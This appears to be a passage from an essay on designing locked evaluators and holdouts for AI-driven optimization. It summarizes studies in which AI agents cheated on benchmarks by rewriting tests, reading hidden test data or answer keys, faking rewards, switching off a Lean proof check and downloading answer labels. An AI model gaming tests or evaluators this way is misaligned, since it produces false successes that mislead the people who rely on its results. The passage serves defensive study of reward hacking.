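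Short trial runs can miss cheating that starts late. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had people label 456 runs of AI agents on three public benchmarks. In the runs with cheating, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through and the median first success 76% of the way through, so a trial that stopped halfway would have missed most of the cheating.

### Two locks in four combinations

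Atinafu and Cohen's *RewardHackingAgents* comes close to this procedure. Agents edited code for three machine learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The study tested two ways to inflate the score: changing the code that reports it and reading the test data during training.

It also had two locks. One computed the score with clean code from outside the agent's workspace, and the other stopped the training script from opening the test data. A scripted attacker tried both routes the locks were meant to block, in 120 episodes per condition with each of two language models. Other agents, told only to improve the score, ran for 240 episodes per condition with each model.

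| Locks | Script changed the score | Script read the test data | Unprompted agents cheated successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scoring only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only one of the two locks in place, the script could still cheat in every episode. Testing the scoring lock only against attacks on scoring would have made it look perfect.

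The unprompted agents never tried to read the test data, so for them the scoring lock alone was enough. A designer who had watched only these agents might have left out the data lock, and a different agent could then have read the test data.

The 50% figure may not show how often a typical agent tampers. It was the same for both models, and each of two agent designs supplied half the episodes, so it may only reflect the mix of designs, with one tampering every time and the other never. The models were also small and old. One was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and the other was a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion.

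Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control agent that changed nothing. With no locks, its reported score differed from the trusted one in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. They labelled these cases inconclusive because there was no sign of tampering. A gap between the two scores therefore doesn't prove cheating, but it is a reason to look at the logs.

Locking the scoring made the unprompted agents' episodes 25–31% longer. With that slowdown, a night of 100 autoresearch experiments would shrink to about 76 to 80. Using both locks made the control agent's episodes only about 2% longer, because an agent that makes no changes triggers fewer extra checks.

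The study left out attacks on the operating system and leaks through side channels such as timing. Its file log covers only the main process, so it can miss files that the training script opens through a second program. A designer whose agent has a command line would have to add these routes to the list.

### Larger sets of locks

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested four measures on 13 models doing multi-step work such as cleaning data and searching logs:

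| Measure | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomize file names or plant a code that must appear in later results | 5.2% |
| Check that the agent did each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Remove files that reveal answers | 4.1% |
| Grade outside the agent's environment, with strict rules for reading its output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with all four measures (82.8%) as with none (83.2%). The measures' separate reductions in cheating add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 available, so the measures must overlap. No single measure removed as much as half of the cheating. Finding the overlap and the limited effect of each measure required testing them separately, not only as a full set.

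Zheng and colleagues compared more locks with a method that takes fewer resources. They took 419 recorded episodes of cheating, from 178 tasks, and worked out which ones each lock would have made impossible.

| Lock | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|
| Run the evaluator in a separate environment | 82–95% of the tasks open to each of four kinds of cheating, including reading hidden answers and faking the reward |
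| Run the agent as a user with few privileges | About half of the tasks where agents could read hidden material or change trusted files |
| Make the task's files read-only | A third of the tasks where agents could change trusted files |
| Restrict system calls | 2% |
| Block network access | 2% |

A sixth lock, which hid the evaluator's files until scoring, provided most of the protection against reading hidden answers that a separate environment did.

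These figures are probably optimistic. The recorded agents chose their routes without the lock in place, and nobody reran them with it to see what they would try instead. If Yudkowsky's argument about nearest unblocked strategies is right, some of them would have found another way.

Two kinds of failure persisted under every lock. An evaluator may treat an error as a pass, or its criterion may be so weak that a bad submission satisfies it. In one recorded case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, and a locked, isolated evaluator rebuilt its submission from scratch. But the one file the agent was supposed to submit could also change the evaluator's settings. The agent's file contained a setting that switched off the kernel's check, so an invalid proof earned full marks.

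### Editable, read-only and hidden tests

Measuring cheating usually requires someone to decide which successes were honest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description, for example by requiring the same function call to return two different values. They instructed models to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any submission that passed had violated those instructions.

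When the tests were editable, GPT-5 passed 54% of the software-repair tasks with self-contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The researchers then compared three levels of access:

- With **editable** tests, the Claude models cheated mainly by rewriting the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.
- **Read-only** tests stopped the rewriting without the loss of honest performance that hiding them caused. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Models could still write code that recognized a particular test, or return an object that claims to equal whatever the test compares it with.
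- **Hidden** tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks.

So the read-only setting removed one route, and its effect depended on whether the model had been relying on that route. Three commercial coding agents worked on tasks they could finish only by getting around a read-only file. They got around it in 89–100% of runs when the file was source code and in 40–94% when it was a test.

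When the models could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option can make a model less likely to cheat, but it doesn't block any way of cheating, so a designer would have to measure its effect again for every new model.

### How to read a result of zero

With both of Atinafu and Cohen's locks on, the scripted attacks failed in all 120 episodes for each model. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in every episode, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in n episodes is

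(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 3% and n = 120, this is about 2.6%, so a true success rate above 3% would be unlikely to produce this result. The paper's 95% interval also has an upper end of 3%. After n clean episodes, the upper limit is roughly 3.7 / n.

An optimizer that gets around the constraint in 3% of experiments has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in a night of 100 experiments, and selection by score will then keep the script that cheated. To reduce that chance to 5%, the rate per experiment would have to be about 0.05%. Showing this by testing alone would take about 7,200 episodes without a violation.

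The formula also assumes that each episode is a new draw from the attacks that matter. A script repeats the same attacks, so 120 episodes on three tasks may provide little more information than three would. Under the scoring lock, the reported score is the trusted score by construction, so an attack on the reporting code can't succeed. The zero mostly confirms that the researchers built the locks correctly, and it doesn't put an upper bound on how often attacks outside the script would succeed.

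A result of zero from the real optimizer is more informative about that optimizer, but the route may still be open. Running the scripted attack under the same conditions shows whether it is. Zheng and colleagues give an honest run a different verdict depending on whether the task has an open route.

The automatic detector may also have missed some cheating. Thaman checked 50 runs that it had passed and found no cheating, but by the rule of thumb, up to about 7% of such runs could still contain some. The measured rate with all four protections in place was 0.8%, so the true rate could be several times higher.

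One remedy is to provoke cheating and check whether the detector flags it. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build other agents. The models nearly always refused when asked outright to attack the evaluation, so the researchers withheld an access key that the finished agent needed, which left little chance of honest success. Seven of eight runs then broke the rules, and an automated auditor agreed with a person about all eight. This is a sensible check, but eight out of eight is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 63%.

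Detection accuracy also depends on the evidence available to the detector. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a language model that read only the agent's transcript and the final result classified 36% of runs correctly. Their own method, which used records from the surrounding system, such as what the evaluator actually received, was correct on 96% of the runs where it reached a verdict. It abstained on one run in eight.

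### When to test again

A test result applies to the optimizer and tasks tested. Thaman gave the 13 models a standard and a hard version of each task, with the same opportunities to cheat in both. Honest solutions to the hard versions took about twice as many steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% on the standard versions to 1.8% on the hard ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically significant on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models, so a 0% rate on easy tasks shouldn't be assumed to hold on hard ones.

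Zhong and colleagues, however, found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because a model has to understand a task before it can fake a solution. The two studies differ in whether an honest solution exists, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, it's safer to test on the kind of task the optimizer will face.

The type of task can matter even more. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 tasks, without suggesting that they cheat. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, such as designing an evaluation and reporting the result, but in only 2.9% of attempts at narrow tasks, such as making a piece of code faster. Testing a constraint only on narrow tasks could therefore underestimate the problem tenfold. A single attempt is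 also almost no help in estimating how often one model cheats on one task, because by the formula above, one clean run is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 97.5%.

More feedback can also increase cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, allowing several submissions and reporting which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest performance from 80% to 83%, so designers have a reason to allow it.

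A designer should therefore repeat the test after changing the model, the kind of task, the number of attempts or the feedback, even if nobody has touched the lock. The old attack scripts are easy to rerun and will show if the lock has stopped working, but they don't cover routes that only the new model can find, so the designer also has to search for new routes. Thaman expects this to get harder, because better models may find subtler exploits.

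Even a strongly isolated constraint needs to be tested under search. Lu and colleagues kept the answers in a separate container and added the final scoring script only after development had ended, but GPT-5.3-Codex still extracted answers during an ordinary run. Their design has a visible weakness, though, because the container that holds the answers also loads and runs each submitted agent, so code written by the optimizer executes next to the data it isn't supposed to see.

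### A locked evaluator in economics

The winning score in a long search tends to overstate how good the winner is, even if nobody tampers with anything. Suppose 200 scripts are equally good, but each one's measured error varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 2%. The best of the 200 will look about 5.5% better than it is. Locking the evaluator doesn't prevent this, because each score is calculated correctly from the data provided.

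The usual remedy is a holdout, meaning data that the optimizer never sees and that the researcher scores only after the search has ended. Shin used one in the euro area forecasting experiment described earlier. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin then assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each winner on it once. The errors below are relative to a simple average of the forecasts, so anything under 1 is an improvement:

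| Search | Experiments | Error in the search | Error on later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three winners scored well during the search. On later data, Runs 1 and 2 each kept about 39% of their improvement, and Run 3 did worse than the simple average. The search scores did not predict this, since Run 3 had scored better than Run 1.

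The holdout is also weak evidence because it contains only 36 quarters. None of the improvements is statistically significant. When Shin rebuilt the whole dataset from current sources, Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed, but Run 3 went from 1.089, worse than the average, to 0.962, slightly better. The results suggest that Run 3's advantage disappeared, but they don't show that its method is harmful.

The limit on which file the agent could edit held throughout, but the agent broke the written rule against combining methods. Shin describes this as a difference between the scripts that pass every mechanical check and the smaller set that the researcher had in mind. A search can produce scripts outside that smaller set that still pass every check.

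The holdout couldn't detect this drift, because breaking the rule helped in one run and hurt in another. Run 2 moved away from plain tuning and did best on later data, while Run 3 stayed closest to the assigned method and did worst. But within Run 3, blending in a second method worsened the error on later data from 1.020 to 1.089, even though it improved the search error from 0.869 to 0.808. A designer who cares about the rule therefore has to read the scripts or the log.

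### What holdouts miss

A holdout is good at exposing memorized answers and lucky choices, because neither carries over to new data, but some kinds of cheating do. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports on several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one case, agents passed 100% of the tests by reading answer keys left in their environment, when their real ability was about 68%. If the holdout's answers had been stored in the same place, the agents could have passed that too. A designer therefore has to run the holdout in a clean environment as well as use different questions.

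A faulty evaluator can make holdout results misleading in the same way. Wahi describes an optimizer that rewrote the instructions for a model rating code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the model's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the placeholder. The error on a holdout scored by the same software would probably have fallen too. Counting a missing rating as a failure would have prevented this.

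Wahi also plants questions that no honest agent can answer correctly, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. This works against an agent that copies every answer from a key. It wouldn't catch one that leaves the suspicious questions alone, and it doesn't test for cheating by other methods.

Holdout tests also require the optimizer to submit something that can be run on new data. If it submits only a list of answers, a correct list doesn't show how it was made. One of the agents that Zheng and colleagues studied had to work out which telecom records referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the answer labels and converted them into the required format. Another agent built a real method from the data provided, and both received full marks. Asking for each agent's program and running it on new records without network access would have distinguished the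 two.

A holdout may also overlap with the model's training data. Shin's holdout wasn't in the agent's workspace during the search, but the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data may have included information about euro area growth after 2016. Shin accepts that keeping a holdout out of the workspace doesn't guarantee that the model hasn't already been trained on it. Using data from after the model's training would avoid this problem, but would require waiting for that data.

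Finally, a holdout becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a researcher scores the winner on it, dislikes the result, changes the setup and scores again, the holdout has become part of the search. Wahi's system warns when the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, which helps spot memorized answers early. But each time somebody responds to a warning, the held-out cases influence which candidates survive. A designer who wants both the warnings and an unbiased final score needs a third set of data, and can use it for scoring only once.
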